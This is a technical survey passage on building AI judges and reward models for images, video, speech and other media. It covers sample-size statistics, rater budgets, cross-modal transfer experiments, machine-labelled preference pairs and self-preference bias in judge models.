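A judge's accuracy on a test set is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on the number of pairs. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95 percent margin is approximately

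1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a judge that is right 75 percent of the time, 100 pairs give a margin of error of 8.5 points either way, 300 pairs give 4.9 and 1,000 give 2.7. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. A test of 300 pairs can show that this judge is better than guessing, but it cannot reliably distinguish it from one that is right 77 percent of the time.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more precise than comparing their scores from different tests, because only the pairs that exactly one judge gets right affect the difference. If those make up 20 percent of the pairs and the judges are close in accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points with 300 pairs and 3 with 1,000.

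The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. PLAYLISTEVAL's 630 pairs come from 327 questions, and a judge that misinterprets a question may get every pair from that question wrong. Showing each pair in both orders helps with position bias but doesn't double the sample, because both verdicts concern the same two outputs. A developer gains more from new prompts than from extra pairs for the old ones.

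### Why training pairs can do with fewer raters

A fixed budget can buy many pairs with one label each or fewer pairs with several labels each. The better choice depends on whether the pairs are for training or testing.

If 70 percent of people prefer output A to output B, a randomly chosen rater will pick A 70 percent of the time. The other 30 percent of labels do limited harm in training, because a Bradley-Terry reward model estimates this kind of probability. Over many similar pairs, it can learn that A is usually better and by roughly how much. The majority of nine raters would pick A about 90 percent of the time. That label is more reliable, but it costs nine times as much and doesn't show how divided people are.

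In a test set, unreliable labels lower the score of even a perfect judge. If every pair divided people 70 to 30, a judge that always picked the more popular output would score 70 percent against single labels and 90 percent against the majority of nine. Single labels also compress the differences between judges. One that picks the popular output 80 percent of the time would score

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62 percent,

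while one that picks it 70 percent of the time would score 58 percent. With nine raters per pair, the scores would be 74 and 66 percent.

*NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a gap of about this size for long generated videos. Three people compared each of 600 pairs on three questions about how well the videos told the story in the prompt. An automatic measure based on a vision-language model matched the human choice 79 to 81 percent of the time when all three people agreed, but only 63 to 67 percent of the time when two did. Wrong labels could explain the whole drop. If a quarter of the two-to-one majorities were wrong, a judge with 80 percent accuracy would match the majority 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65 percent of the time. But pairs that divide people may also be harder for a model, and these results cannot separate the two causes.

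HPDv2 used one annotator for each training ranking and ten for each test pair. For their 1,000-pair speech test, Zhang and colleagues instead kept only pairs with full agreement among raters and no tie. This makes the labels more reliable without requiring more raters, but it also removes the close cases, as in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

The exception is a developer who only wants to know which of two judges is better. In the example above, 9,000 pairs with one label each would rank the judges more reliably than 1,000 pairs with nine labels each, because the larger sample more than makes up for the noisier labels. But the judges' measured accuracy would be too low, and the developer would have to generate nine times as many outputs.

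Using one rater per training pair is safe only if the raters' errors are mostly random. If raters tend to favour the second clip or the longer reply, collecting more labels reinforces that bias in the judge, and having nine raters with the same bias label each pair does not remove it. Developers can cancel the order bias by varying which clip comes first, but for length or loudness they have to choose pairs in which the better output is not usually the longer or louder one.

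More training data helps little if the labels are poor. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked text pairs to their starting set, their reward model hardly improved. A model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, most of them labelled by machines under human guidance, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was many times larger. These results are for text, and a judge of speech or video may need a different amount of data.

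Based on the figures for speech and pay of $12 an hour, a test set of 300 pairs with nine raters each would cost $2,448 if half of the rated pairs had to be dropped. Adding 5,000 training pairs with one rater each would cost $2,267, bringing the total to about $4,700. Many companies and research groups can afford that, so the price of labels is a poor explanation for a shortage of small speech datasets. At $85 an hour, the same project would cost about $33,000. For long video, 5,000 single judgements that each took an hour would cost more than $41,000 even at $8.23 an hour, not including a test set.

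## Training on text or images and judging other modalities

A developer who cannot pay for thousands of new labels may be able to reuse judgements from another medium. In a vision-language or audio-language model, an encoder turns the picture or recording into a series of vectors, which a language model processes along with the text of the request. Such a model can already describe a photograph or answer questions about a recording, so it may only need to learn how to judge. If that skill is located in the language model, the developer could train it on judgements of text, and the model could then judge any medium its encoders can process.

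Ko and colleagues took this idea from multilingual language models, where training on a task in one language often improves results in others. They suggest that this happens because the languages share a representation, and that a representation shared between media might let the ability to judge transfer in the same way. They tested the idea with FLEX-Judge, a model they trained to judge using only 1,000 text examples.

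### How FLEX-Judge learns from text

Ko and colleagues started with JudgeLM-100K, a public collection of text questions, each with two answers and machine-generated scores for both. They rescored the answers with JudgeLRM-7B, an open text judge that writes its reasons before its scores, and dropped every example where its scores differed from those in the collection. This left about 20,000 of the 100,000 examples.

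They then kept the examples with the longest reasoning, assuming that harder cases need more of it. The final set has 500 comparisons of two answers and 500 examples that score a single answer, which they made by removing everything about the second answer from a comparison. They halved the scores in a random share of the examples to change the scale from ten points to five. This variety taught the judge to follow whatever format the instructions ask for, which judges trained without it often failed to do.

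Ko and colleagues used this set to fine-tune two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B for images and video and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for sound as well. Each run took about an hour and a half on two GPUs.

The normal version, which gives its reasons before its verdict, scored 48.6 percent on VL-RewardBench, while a version trained to give its verdict before its reasons scored only 39.3 percent. A developer who starts from a stronger model may gain less from putting the reasons first. *Omni-Reward* tested general models as judges and found that reasoning first helped the weaker ones but did little for the stronger ones.

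The figure of 1,000 understates how much data FLEX-Judge relied on, because JudgeLRM had already learned to judge and the filter used 100,000 existing scores. But all of that data was text, which is plentiful.

### Why more text made it worse at images

When Ko and colleagues trained the judge on more text, it improved on text benchmarks but got worse on two image benchmarks. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. The language model had learned to use the vectors that the image encoder produces. Training on text changes the language model's weights, and because the examples contain no images, the training loss does not penalise changes that make the model worse at using those vectors.

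One remedy is to train on text that requires only small changes to the model. Training raises the score (the logit) of each word in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. This factor is 0.1 for a word at 90 percent and 0.8 for a word at 20 percent. FLEX-Judge's training text was written by JudgeLRM-7B, which is built on the same language model, so the sentences were already fairly probable for FLEX-Judge. Ko and colleagues also had JudgeLRM-7B write with little randomness, which lowered the initial loss further.

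At 1,000 examples, the damage was slight. Accuracy fell from 80.8 to 80.3 percent on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, and rose from 67.5 to 72.1 percent on OK-VQA, which asks questions about pictures that require outside knowledge.

### Results on images, video and speech

The table compares FLEX-Judge with the models it was built on and with a stronger or specially trained alternative. The first two rows come from MLLM-as-a-Judge, the 2024 image benchmark. LLaVA-Critic is a judge trained on 113,000 examples about images.

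| Test | Before training | FLEX-Judge | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for answers about images (correlation) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.31 (LLaVA-Critic) |
| Pairs of answers about images, no ties (%) | 42.5 | 65.5 | 68.9 (LLaVA-Critic) |
| VL-RewardBench (%) | 36.3 | 48.6 | 43.7 (LLaVA-Critic) |
| Edited images, GenAI-Bench (%) | 38.6 | 47.4 | 53.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Generated video, GenAI-Bench (%) | 37.6 | 44.8 | 48.5 (GPT-4o) |
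| Speech quality, NISQA (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.89 (specialised predictor) |
| Speech quality, BVCC (correlation) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.90 (specialised predictor) |
| Speaker similarity, VoxSim (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.84 (specialised predictor) |

The gains on images and video from so little text are impressive. Some of them probably come from better-formed verdicts. The untrained model scored 42.5 percent on pairs without ties, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declared a tie or gave no usable answer. The GenAI-Bench scores look low partly because that test allows four verdicts, including "both good" and "both bad".

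FLEX-Judge's win over LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench is weaker evidence than it seems, because FLEX-Judge started from a better model. LLaVA-Critic started from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an older model that scored 29.6 percent. Training added 14.1 points to that score, while FLEX-Judge's training added 12.3 points with less than a hundredth of the examples. FLEX-Judge's final score of 48.6 percent is still below chance, on a benchmark made largely of pairs that small models get wrong. GPT-4o scored 65.8 percent.

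In judging generated images, FLEX-Judge beats three scalar judges trained on human preferences by a large margin only on safety, though Ko and colleagues report this lead for generated images in general. In judging whether an image matches its prompt, with ties excluded, the image version of FLEX-Judge scored 59.1 percent, while HPS v2.1, one of the three scalar judges, scored 70.1 percent.

The speech results are much worse. BVCC is a set of synthetic voices from past speech synthesis competitions, each rated by listeners. FLEX-Judge's correlation of 0.08 means that its scores account for less than 1 percent of the variation in those ratings (0.08² = 0.006), compared with about 81 percent for the specialised predictor. The predictor was trained on each dataset's own ratings, while FLEX-Judge used the same instructions for all of them, but this difference cannot explain a correlation near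 zero, because a judge that is consistently too strict or too generous still gets a high correlation if it orders the clips correctly.

FLEX-Judge did better on NISQA, perhaps because NISQA's recordings include noise and transmission faults, which are easier to notice than a slightly unnatural voice. It may also have struggled with BVCC partly because it scored one clip at a time. In *Omni-Reward*'s tests, general models were 18 to 29 points more accurate when they compared two outputs than when they scored each alone. But on VoxSim, where the judge hears two clips and rates how similar the speakers sound, FLEX-Judge's correlation was still only 0.27. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.66 on VoxSim and 0.26 on BVCC, so a larger general model judges speech better, but still not well enough to replace a specialised predictor of speech quality.

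### Does quality matter more than the medium?

Ko and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data matters more than its medium. They trained a second version of the image judge on 1,000 image examples from the human corrections in RLHF-V. They had FLEX-Judge write the reasoning and kept examples in which it preferred the same answer as the human annotators. The new version scored 43.8 percent on VL-RewardBench, 4.8 points below the text-trained one.

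The experiment changed the quality of the training examples as well as their medium. The text examples had passed a check against GPT-4o's scores, while FLEX-Judge had written and selected the image examples itself, and Ko and colleagues acknowledge that these may be of lower quality. Selecting pairs that FLEX-Judge already judges correctly also removes the visual mistakes it most needs to learn from. On pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge with ties allowed, the image-trained version scored 19.8 percent, less than half the untrained model's score. A drop that large is more likely to come from a fault in the examples, such as a narrow answer format, than from the use of images.

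The result shows that poor image data can be worse for training than good text, and a separate test found that carefully chosen text works better than randomly chosen text. A fair comparison of text and images would apply the same filter to both sets and use a stronger model to write and check the image judgements.

### A judge of molecules

Ko and colleagues also built a judge for molecules, a modality with no preference data. They started with Mol-LLaMA, a language model with encoders for the two- and three-dimensional structure of molecules. They removed the small adapter layers that had fitted its language model to chemistry, trained the language model on the same 1,000 text judgements, and put the adapters back.

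They tested the new judge on predicting whether a molecule passes easily through an artificial membrane, a laboratory measure relevant to how well the body absorbs drugs. Mol-LLaMA answered correctly 72.5 percent of the time when the prompt explained the task, and accuracy rose to 77.5 percent when the judge picked the best of 16 answers. A majority vote over the same 16 answers would be a useful comparison, since it needs no judge.

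The judge also labelled training data. For each question, Mol-LLaMA wrote one answer with moderate randomness and another with more. Ko and colleagues kept the pair only if the judge preferred the less random answer in both presentation orders, leaving 4,253 pairs. They trained Mol-LLaMA on these with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and accuracy reached 80.1 percent. But the preferred answer was always the less random one, so the training could have worked by making Mol-LLaMA more cautious. A control trained to prefer the less random answer in every pair, without consulting the judge, would separate this effect from the judge's contribution.

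One of the paper's own examples gives a reason for doubt, because the judge preferred the worse of two descriptions of a molecule. The molecule's chemical name includes a naphthalene group and a chain like that of an amino acid. One answer called it a relative of the opioid fentanyl, and the other described an amino acid derivative with naphthalene groups. The second is closer, although it gets details wrong. The judge gave the fentanyl answer 9 points and the other 4. In its reasoning, it accepted the mistaken name "N-acetylfentanyl" from the first answer and judged both answers against it, criticising the second for not describing an opioid.

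The method also needs a language model that can reason at some length. The method failed when Ko and colleagues tried it on 3D-LLM, which reads three-dimensional point clouds. 3D-LLM's language model could handle only 512 tokens at a time and had little training in reasoning.

### Omni-Reward: judging audio and 3D without training on them

Jin and colleagues tried a different version of the idea in *Omni-Reward*, with far more data and several media. Their training set, Omni-RewardData, has 317,000 preference pairs. About half compare answers about images, and the rest compare text answers, generated images or, in a small number of cases, generated videos. None of the pairs involve audio or 3D objects.

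Most of the pairs, 248,000, come from existing datasets and record only which output is better overall. The other 69,000 also state a criterion. For these, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that a user might have for an existing pair and labeled which output meets it better, and three other models checked the label. These examples teach the judge that the better output can depend on the criterion.

Jin and colleagues trained two judges. Omni-RewardModel-BT is a scalar judge built on MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small omni-modal model. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train only the language model and the layer that produces the score, leaving the image and audio encoders unchanged. Omni-RewardModel-R1 is a generative judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which cannot take audio as input. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 of the pairs.

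Jin and colleagues' benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 items across nine tasks. Each item has two outputs, a written criterion and a label from three annotators. They dropped 23 percent of the original items because the criterion was too vague or too specific and another 15 percent because the annotators disagreed. The annotators were doctoral students on the project, so the labels reflect a narrow group, but judging by an explicit criterion leaves less room for personal taste than judging overall quality.

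The next table shows the scalar judge's accuracy without ties, in percent. The second column gives the number of pairs for each task in the full training set. The remaining columns give the judge's accuracy before training, after training on text answers only, after training on generated images and video only, and after training on everything.

| What the judge compares | Training pairs | Before | Text only | Generated images and video only | All data | GPT-4o |
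|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74,000 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 59.8 | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| Answers about images | 161,000 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 55.4 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Answers about video | 0 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 59.7 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Answers about audio | 0 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
| Generated images | 70,000 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| Generated video | 12,000 | 61.2 | 49.8 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
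| Generated audio | 0 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
| Generated 3D objects | 0 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Edited images | 0 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 73.9 |
| Average | | 62.2 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 73.7 | 73.1 |

The judge improved on all five tasks for which it had no training pairs. The columns for partial training suggest that judging transferred between media mainly when the kind of output stayed the same. Training on text alone raised accuracy on answers about audio almost as much as the full set did, but it lowered accuracy on generated images and video to the level of guessing. Training on generated images and video raised accuracy on those outputs but lowered it on every task with written answers.

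The scores of the models Jin and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Models that judged answers about images well usually judged answers about video well too, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between such tasks. Most correlations among tasks with generated images, video or 3D objects were between 0.7 and 0.8.

The 3D result is less remarkable than it looks because the judge receives only pictures of each object from several angles, and a judge of generated images already handles pictures. Training on generated images and video alone produced almost all of the gain.

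Generated audio is a harder test because the training data contained no audio. The judge scored 66.4 percent, which is clearly above chance and above GPT-4o's audio model. However, the annotators wrote roughly three criteria for each pair of clips, so the 411 items probably cover only about 137 pairs, and the score is uncertain by up to eight points either way. All the clips also came from one generator. They are general sounds made from short descriptions, so they are a poor guide to judging voices.

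Without the training examples that stated a criterion, accuracy on written answers about audio fell from 75.5 to 59.3 percent, below the untrained model, although none of those examples contained audio. Accuracy on generated audio hardly changed. The judge had evidently learned from text and images how to apply a criterion, and could also do so for answers about sound. General models are also less accurate at this task. When the criterion favoured a different output from the one a model would have chosen by itself, accuracy was 26 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 19 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

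Each model's average covers only the tasks it can attempt, so the average of 73.7 percent may not be directly comparable with others. On the seven tasks without audio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 76.7 percent and the scalar judge averaged 74.5 percent. The generative judge scored 69.7 percent, but it had a different base model and about a thirtieth of the data, so its lower score does not show which design is better.

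On VL-RewardBench, the scalar judge scored 76.3 percent overall, 94.2 percent on hallucination and only 60.4 percent on reasoning. The hallucination score is probably too high, because the judge's training set, Omni-RewardData, contains 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public dataset that overlaps with about a quarter of the benchmark.

### Mixing text into an image judge

A developer who has some image preference data can also add text preference data. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same scalar judge, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on several public preference datasets. The best text dataset gave an average score of 71.7 percent on three multimodal benchmarks. Two well-known image datasets, RLAIF-V and MMPR, gave lower averages (65.1 and 64.0), and a third image dataset gave a higher one (74.0).

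The averages hide a large gap in perception. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, judges trained only on text scored 58 to 63 percent, while those trained on the three image sets scored 78 to 96 percent. Even allowing for the overlap with RLAIF-V, training on text did much less to teach judges to notice when a response describes something that isn't in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues credit text mainly with improving judgements of safety and mathematics, because text datasets contain a lot of both. Their figures support this only in part. The highest safety score (97.7 percent) came from MMPR, an image dataset, and the highest mathematics score (79.0 percent) came from another. The clearest finding is that datasets differ greatly within each medium, so a developer should test a small sample of a dataset before training on all of it.

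The final judge, BaseReward, was trained on 2.8 million pairs, about a fifth of them text. It scored 82.2 percent on VL-RewardBench and 72.8 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. The main comparison used each dataset alone, so it does not show how much the text helped when combined with the other data. Adding image pairs to the text data did not improve judgments of plain text, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate judge for that.

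They also used BaseReward to train a smaller vision-language model. Its win rate in a test of conversations about images rose from 48.4 to 54.0 percent, but its accuracy on visual mathematics fell from 61.8 to 60.9 percent. When a program first checked each response for the correct answer and BaseReward scored only the responses without it, accuracy on mathematics rose to 64.3 percent and the conversational gain remained.

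*MSRL* (Wang et al., 2026) trained a judge in stages instead of mixing all the data together. The first stage used reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences, with the image encoder frozen. The next stage replaced the images in existing preference pairs with captions, so that the judge could be trained on visual tasks in text form. This stage also added a small reward for naming the task correctly and kept some of the earlier text examples in the training data to prevent forgetting.

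Wang and colleagues then had the judge write several judgements from each caption, and kept the most confident one that agreed with the majority verdict. They trained the judge to produce that caption and judgement from the picture itself. They finished with reinforcement learning on a limited set of real image and video pairs. Accuracy rose from 66.6 to 75.9 percent on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2 to 80.5 percent on Multimodal RewardBench.

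*MSRL* used 400 times as much text as FLEX-Judge and still improved on images, so training on a large amount of text need not harm a judge's ability to assess images if training on images follows. The method reduces the need for new labels but depends on existing multimodal labels in both the caption stage and the final stage. Captions omit most of what is in an image, so the middle stages can teach little about flaws that people wouldn't mention when describing the picture.

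### Judging transfers better than perception

JudgeAnything, a benchmark with 15 combinations of input and output, provides another test of FLEX-Judge. Text training raised the omni-modal version's accuracy in judging written answers about audio from 51.5 to 67.0 percent. For audio generated from text, accuracy rose only from 39.5 to 40.5 percent, and for audio generated from other audio it fell from 40.5 to 38.0 percent. Audio generated from a picture was an exception, with accuracy rising from 32.5 to 72.5 percent. The other results suggest that the training improved the model's ability to assess claims about a sound more than its ability to judge the quality of the sound itself.

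Safety judgements transfer for a similar reason. *OmniGuard* (2025) trained a safety judge on three of the four media of text, images, video and audio, then tested it on the fourth, and found substantial transfer in every case. Leaving out text hurt the judge's performance on audio, where one of the tests consists of text prompts read aloud by a synthesiser. A dangerous request is equally dangerous in speech, so judging it requires little beyond understanding the words, unless the threat depends on tone of voice.

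Using a larger model does not reliably fix errors of perception. When Ko and colleagues applied their method to a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on VL-RewardBench's general questions rose from 46.1 to 54.5 percent, but accuracy on hallucination fell from 43.4 to 41.9 percent. They trained the larger model by a lighter method, which may partly explain these results. Training aimed at perception helps a little. After Park and colleagues retrained FLEX-Judge to resist answers that contradict the picture, its accuracy on two pairwise measures rose by 2 and 4 points.

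Training on varied tasks also seems to help. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges trained for a single task generalise poorly, and that joint training on several visual tasks improved results on tasks the judge had not seen.

A developer building a judge of written answers about audio or video can reasonably start with text preferences that state a criterion, and pay for new labels only where tests reveal errors. A judge of generated images needs at least some training on images. Text is nearly useless for training a judge of how natural a voice sounds, and it can also teach the wrong preferences, since listeners and readers do not always prefer the same reply.

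## Preference pairs labelled by machines

Developers who lack enough human labels can also have machines label the training pairs. The methods differ in how much they rely on another model's judgment. The most reliant method copies a stronger model's verdicts. Others insert an error into one of two responses, or check both against an answer key, so the label follows from how the pair was built. Some projects keep a core of human ratings and use models for the remaining work.

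### Copying a stronger model's verdicts

The first open judges of answers about images, in 2024, were trained largely to imitate OpenAI's models. In *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) aimed to train a judge that could apply any criterion a user might write. They wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, and GPT-4V expanded these to 15,000, three for each of 5,000 images. GPT-4V then wrote two instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one intended to deserve each score from 1 to 5. This produced 150,000 responses, each with written feedback. Lee and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, to write the feedback followed by the score.

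GPT-4V wrote each response to fit a score chosen beforehand, so a label is correct only if the response really deserves that score. On LLaVA-Bench, the larger version's scores correlated with GPT-4V's at 0.786, about the same as GPT-4V's correlation with itself across repeated runs (0.769). The correlation with human scores was 0.639, on only 15 questions. On VisIT-Bench, which contains more charts and diagrams, the correlation with GPT-4V fell to 0.574. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the training images, mostly everyday scenes, and partly to LLaVA-1.5's weakness at reading text in pictures, which training on GPT-4V's judgements does little to fix.

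*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a judge mostly on responses that existing models had given. GPT-4o scored 72,782 of them one at a time and explained each score. Another 40,100 examples are pairs of responses. For 25,000 of these, the preference or tie comes from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback. For the other 15,100, more than a third of the pairs, it comes from people, through LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for all the pairs.

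They tested the judge on 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers about images. Excluding ties, the 72-billion-parameter version matched the human choice about as often as GPT-4o did, 73.6 percent of the time against 73.4 percent, but its base model had already scored 70.8 percent. The seven-billion-parameter version gained more, rising from 64.0 to 72.2 percent. When scoring single answers on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the larger version agreed less with people than GPT-4o, the model it was trained to imitate. Its scores correlated with human ones at 0.393, and GPT-4o's at 0.439.

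Xiong and colleagues estimate that three rounds of training with GPT-4o as the reward model would cost about $690. Using an open copy instead would save a single project only a modest amount, but the copy also stays the same if the company changes or withdraws the original.

### What the copy inherits

A judge trained on another model's labels can learn that model's biases as well as its skill. The most direct evidence comes from text. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge trained on GPT-4's labels with one trained on GPT-3.5's. The GPT-4 version was more accurate on standard benchmarks, but it ranked GPT-4's own answers too high. It rewarded vividness and depth of knowledge, which are typical of GPT-4, and overlooked serious flaws such as being off topic.

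*Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias, in which judges favour models trained on data that the judges generated. The bias is hardest to detect on subjective questions. A team that uses one commercial model both to write training data for its generator and to label pairs for its judge may therefore reward the generator for resembling that model.

Prometheus-Vision gave its highest scores to GPT-4V, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4V was the best model or whether the judge favoured its teacher. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations using image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human reference captions and once without. The researchers adjusted the scores first for how high each judge's scores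 were overall, then for how good each captioner was according to the judges as a group. A positive result means that, after these adjustments, a judge scores a captioner higher than the other judges do.

All twelve models favoured their own captions in this sense. Without reference captions, self-preference was 1.08 for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum of 3.3 for twelve judges. These values measure how far a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds, so a large value can come from a small difference in scores. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives, invented a beekeeper, and gave its own caption full marks, while most other judges scored the caption below their usual level.

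Some models also favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5 preferred captions from two successors that reused parts of its training pipeline, and models built on Qwen tended to favour each other. Koyama and colleagues suspect shared data and components, but they cannot confirm this for closed models. They did not test judges trained on another model's verdicts, though such training is an obvious way to introduce the same bias.

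Combining several labellers reduces self-preference. Koyama and colleagues used a weighted combination of five judges, fitting the weights on about 26,000 human ratings, and its self-preference was 0.15. Its rank correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one captioning benchmark (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). However, each label requires running five models, and a developer short of labels may not have that many human ratings to fit the weights.

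### Building the answer into the pair

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge without a teacher model. The judge is based on the open model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and learns from pairs generated by the same model. They repeated the three training stages four times.

The first stage uses 100,000 image prompts to produce pairs of responses in which one is presumed better. For descriptions and other long answers, the model writes two responses and introduces errors into one of them. It answers short-answer questions 16 times each. If at least five responses give the same answer, the most common answer becomes the preferred one, though it may be wrong, and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the rejected one.

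In the second stage, the current judge compares the two responses several times, in both orders, and writes its reasons each time. To limit position bias, Lin and colleagues keep a pair only if the judge picks the intended winner in both orders. The third stage is supervised fine-tuning on the remaining reasons and verdicts, and the new judge replaces the old one.

The share of data that passed rose from 19 percent at the start to 43 percent by the fourth round. With one verdict in each order, random guessing would pass 25 percent of the time, so some of the early reasons probably came with verdicts that were right by chance.

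### One pair, from prompt to label

One of the pairs in the paper starts with a photograph of a red double-decker bus marked "Brighton Open Top" and a request to describe it. The model writes two descriptions and leaves one unchanged. That one mentions a red bus, parked cars, tall white buildings and a cloudy sky. The model then rewrites the other, with instructions to replace one or two details but keep the length, structure and style. In the rewritten version, the bus is blue and driving away from the camera. The direction may be the second planted error, since the description also mentions the bus's front window.

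The unchanged description automatically gets the label "better". Nobody checks either description against the photograph.

The judge now has to find the error. In the first round it chose the description of the red bus for the wrong reason. It accepted both colours as accurate and found that description "more detailed and engaging". This reasoning went into the training data if the judge made the same choice with the order of the descriptions reversed. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links such reliance on the text to a tendency to put informativeness first. By the third round the judge gave the wrong colour in the other description as a reason for its choice. The finished training example contains the photograph, the request, both descriptions, the judge's reasons and its verdict.

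In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the reasons from later rounds were better in 55 percent of cases and those from early rounds in 10 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the judge learned more than which response to pick.

The label can still be wrong, because the unchanged description may contain mistakes. The planted errors can also be too obvious. In another example from the paper, the model turned a downtown of glass skyscrapers in afternoon sunlight into a quiet suburb of brick colonial buildings, 10 to 15 storeys high, in evening moonlight. It made far more than two changes, and the result is odd enough for a judge to reject without seeing the picture. Altering the picture instead of the words prevents the judge from doing this, and also helps to test whether it uses the image.

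### Where the self-trained judge improved

The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent before training and after four rounds, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Test | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average | 38.3 | 53.8 | 62.4 |
| – general questions | 29.7 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
| – hallucination | 30.4 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| – reasoning | 54.9 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 49.9 | 53.9 | 71.3 |
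| – general | 59.0 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| – knowledge | 50.6 | 55.6 | 72.0 |
| – reasoning | 51.7 | 53.1 | 64.9 |
| – safety | 31.7 | 32.9 | 66.8 |
| – short questions about pictures | 56.5 | 68.9 | 87.2 |

Judges improve most when the training pairs resemble the test. Pairs with planted errors help with hallucination, and pairs based on majority answers help with short questions. Performance on safety hardly changed, and Lin and colleagues point out that they had generated no harmful responses for training.

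The flat result for general questions on Multimodal RewardBench combines two opposite changes. Accuracy at recognising correct answers rose from 54 to 64 percent on pairs from VisIT-Bench but fell from 58 to 52 percent on captions from NoCaps. Lin and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the NoCaps images are more varied than the training images. The drop is still a concern, because captions are where the method inserts its errors.

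The judge averaged 53.8 percent on VL-RewardBench, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53.6, but neither score is much better than guessing. Training may mainly have removed a tendency that the judge shared with the small models used to select the benchmark's pairs. The judge's average on Multimodal RewardBench is also only about four points better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues also tried using the known correct answers in place of the majority answers. Surprisingly, this worked worse on the relevant tests, partly because more pairs survived the filter when the majority answers were the labels. The majority answers kept some advantage after the team equalised the amount of data, and the team's explanation for this is only a hypothesis.

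The whole process took about 400 hours of GPU time. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent labels would cost $5,000 to $10,000 from GPT-4 and $500,000 to $1 million from people. For 100,000 prompts, human labels would therefore cost $5 to $10 per prompt, near the top of what other projects have paid per pair.

### Reasoning paths with a known answer

For mathematics and other questions with an answer key, a program can label a preference pair by checking which response is right. A judge trained on such pairs may still learn the wrong lesson, for example to prefer longer responses if the correct one is usually longer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Judge-MCTS, a method designed to prevent this.

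The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of choices and concentrates on promising branches. Each branch is a reasoning step written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The search estimates how likely a partial solution is to end correctly and uses the estimate to decide what to extend. A larger model, Seed1.6-VL, guides the selection, so the method still relies partly on another model's judgement. Chen, Yao and colleagues keep successful and failed paths, sort them into short correct, short wrong, long correct and long wrong, and pair each kind of correct path with each kind of wrong one. Length is a poor guide to the label because the correct path can be the longer or the shorter of the two.

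They added 13,000 of these pairs to 142,000 from public datasets and trained a series of judges called M-Judger. To test these judges, they built M-JudgeBench, which has 3,712 pairs in ten parts. Four parts compare a right and a wrong solution of similar length, either short or long, from the same model or from different ones. Three compare responses of unequal length. In the last three, both responses reach the right answer, but one contains a planted visual mistake, logical fallacy or minor slip.

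The hardest part of the test pairs a correct answer, given without any working, with a long, wrong solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer 23.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 4.4 percent. Every model used to build the test had failed these questions, and the general models had to give a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The result therefore shows that when judges cannot work out the answer, they favour the response that includes working.

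The next table shows how each kind of training changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent. The scores for Multimodal RewardBench leave out safety.

| Training | M-JudgeBench | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Public pairs | 53.5 | 77.2 | 65.4 |
| Public and searched pairs | 57.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
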